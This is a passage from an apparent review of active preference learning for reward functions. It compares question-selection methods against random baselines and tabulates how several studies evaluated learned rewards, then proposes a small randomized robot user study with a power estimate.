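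Zhao and Jun tested their other method, the design in rounds with a near-optimality theorem, only on artificial data. They constructed 100 questions with 15 weights. Sixty had large reward gaps, and 40 had gaps of 0.045 to 0.09, so small that a simulated person picks the better option only 51–52% of the time. After about 10,000 answers, and again after about 20,000, the method had separated more estimated gaps from zero than any of the five alternatives. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it asked mostly about the 40 near-ties, which give information about w in only one direction besides its own.

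The theorem does not cover the tested version, because that version uses 75 warm-up answers instead of the very large number in the proof and fits the final weights to answers it collected adaptively. Even this version had 200 answers per question by the end, which is realistic for a simulation but not for one person.

### Evidence that could replace a theorem

Experiments can test whether choosing which questions to ask is worth the effort, but they can't measure how far a method falls short of the best policy, because nobody can compute that policy. Four features of a study make such a test convincing.

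The most important baseline for a question-selection method is choosing questions at random. Random selection needs no belief samples or scoring, and it keeps the data representative. A method that beats volume removal or uncertainty sampling may still do worse than random selection, as some greedy rules did in the lottery simulations.

Answers from real people matter because a simulated annotator usually follows the same choice model that the system assumes. Zhou and Biyik's experiment with crowd labels shows how an advantage can disappear when annotators don't follow that model. Recorded labels are a partial solution, since they come from people but can't show fatigue or reactions to the order of questions. A recorded label also never changes, so an experiment can't use it to test repeated questions.

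A study should also report results after several different numbers of questions, because the final score alone can hide the benefit of active selection if both it and random selection have levelled off by then. The most useful figure is how many random questions it takes to match a given number of chosen ones. If 40 chosen questions work as well as 50 random ones, active selection saves ten answers, and a designer can weigh that against the computation and any waiting time.

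Finally, studies should judge a learned reward by the behaviour it produces. Wilde and colleagues tested which training error best predicts the quality of a robot's path in a new traffic situation. The correlation was 0.92 for the error in the training path and 0.28 for the error in the weights, or 0.80 and 0.27 with extra features. In the mobile-robot task, neither error predicted path quality, because a preference about one area gives little information about a route through other areas. Studies therefore need to test behaviour in the situations that matter, not just in the one used for learning.

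| Study | Random baseline | Source of answers | Budgets | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues, simulations | For the rate of wrong answers | Simulated | Every question in the run | No, accuracy of the weights |
| Bıyık and colleagues, user studies | No | People, live | 15 questions per method | Yes, rated by participants in two of three tasks |
| Wilde and colleagues | No | Simulated | Every question up to 10 | Yes, path error |
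| Zhou and Biyik, main experiment | Yes | Simulated | Every question up to 60 | Yes, trained policies |
| Zhou and Biyik, crowd labels | Yes | People, recorded | Learning curves | No, prediction of labels |
| Zhao and Jun, language-model responses | Yes | People, recorded | Three for response selection | Partly, selected responses judged by other reward models |

None of these studies has all four features. The language-model experiment comes closest, but its judges were other models, and it used the learned reward to select among existing responses, not to train a model.

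A robot study with all four would not need to be large. Each participant could teach one robot with greedy questions and another with random questions, with the order of the robots randomized, and then rate both robots' behaviour after 10, 20 and 40 answers without knowing which was which. With 34 participants, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a standard deviation in the ratings at any one of these points. With 15, as in the 2019 driving study, the difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.
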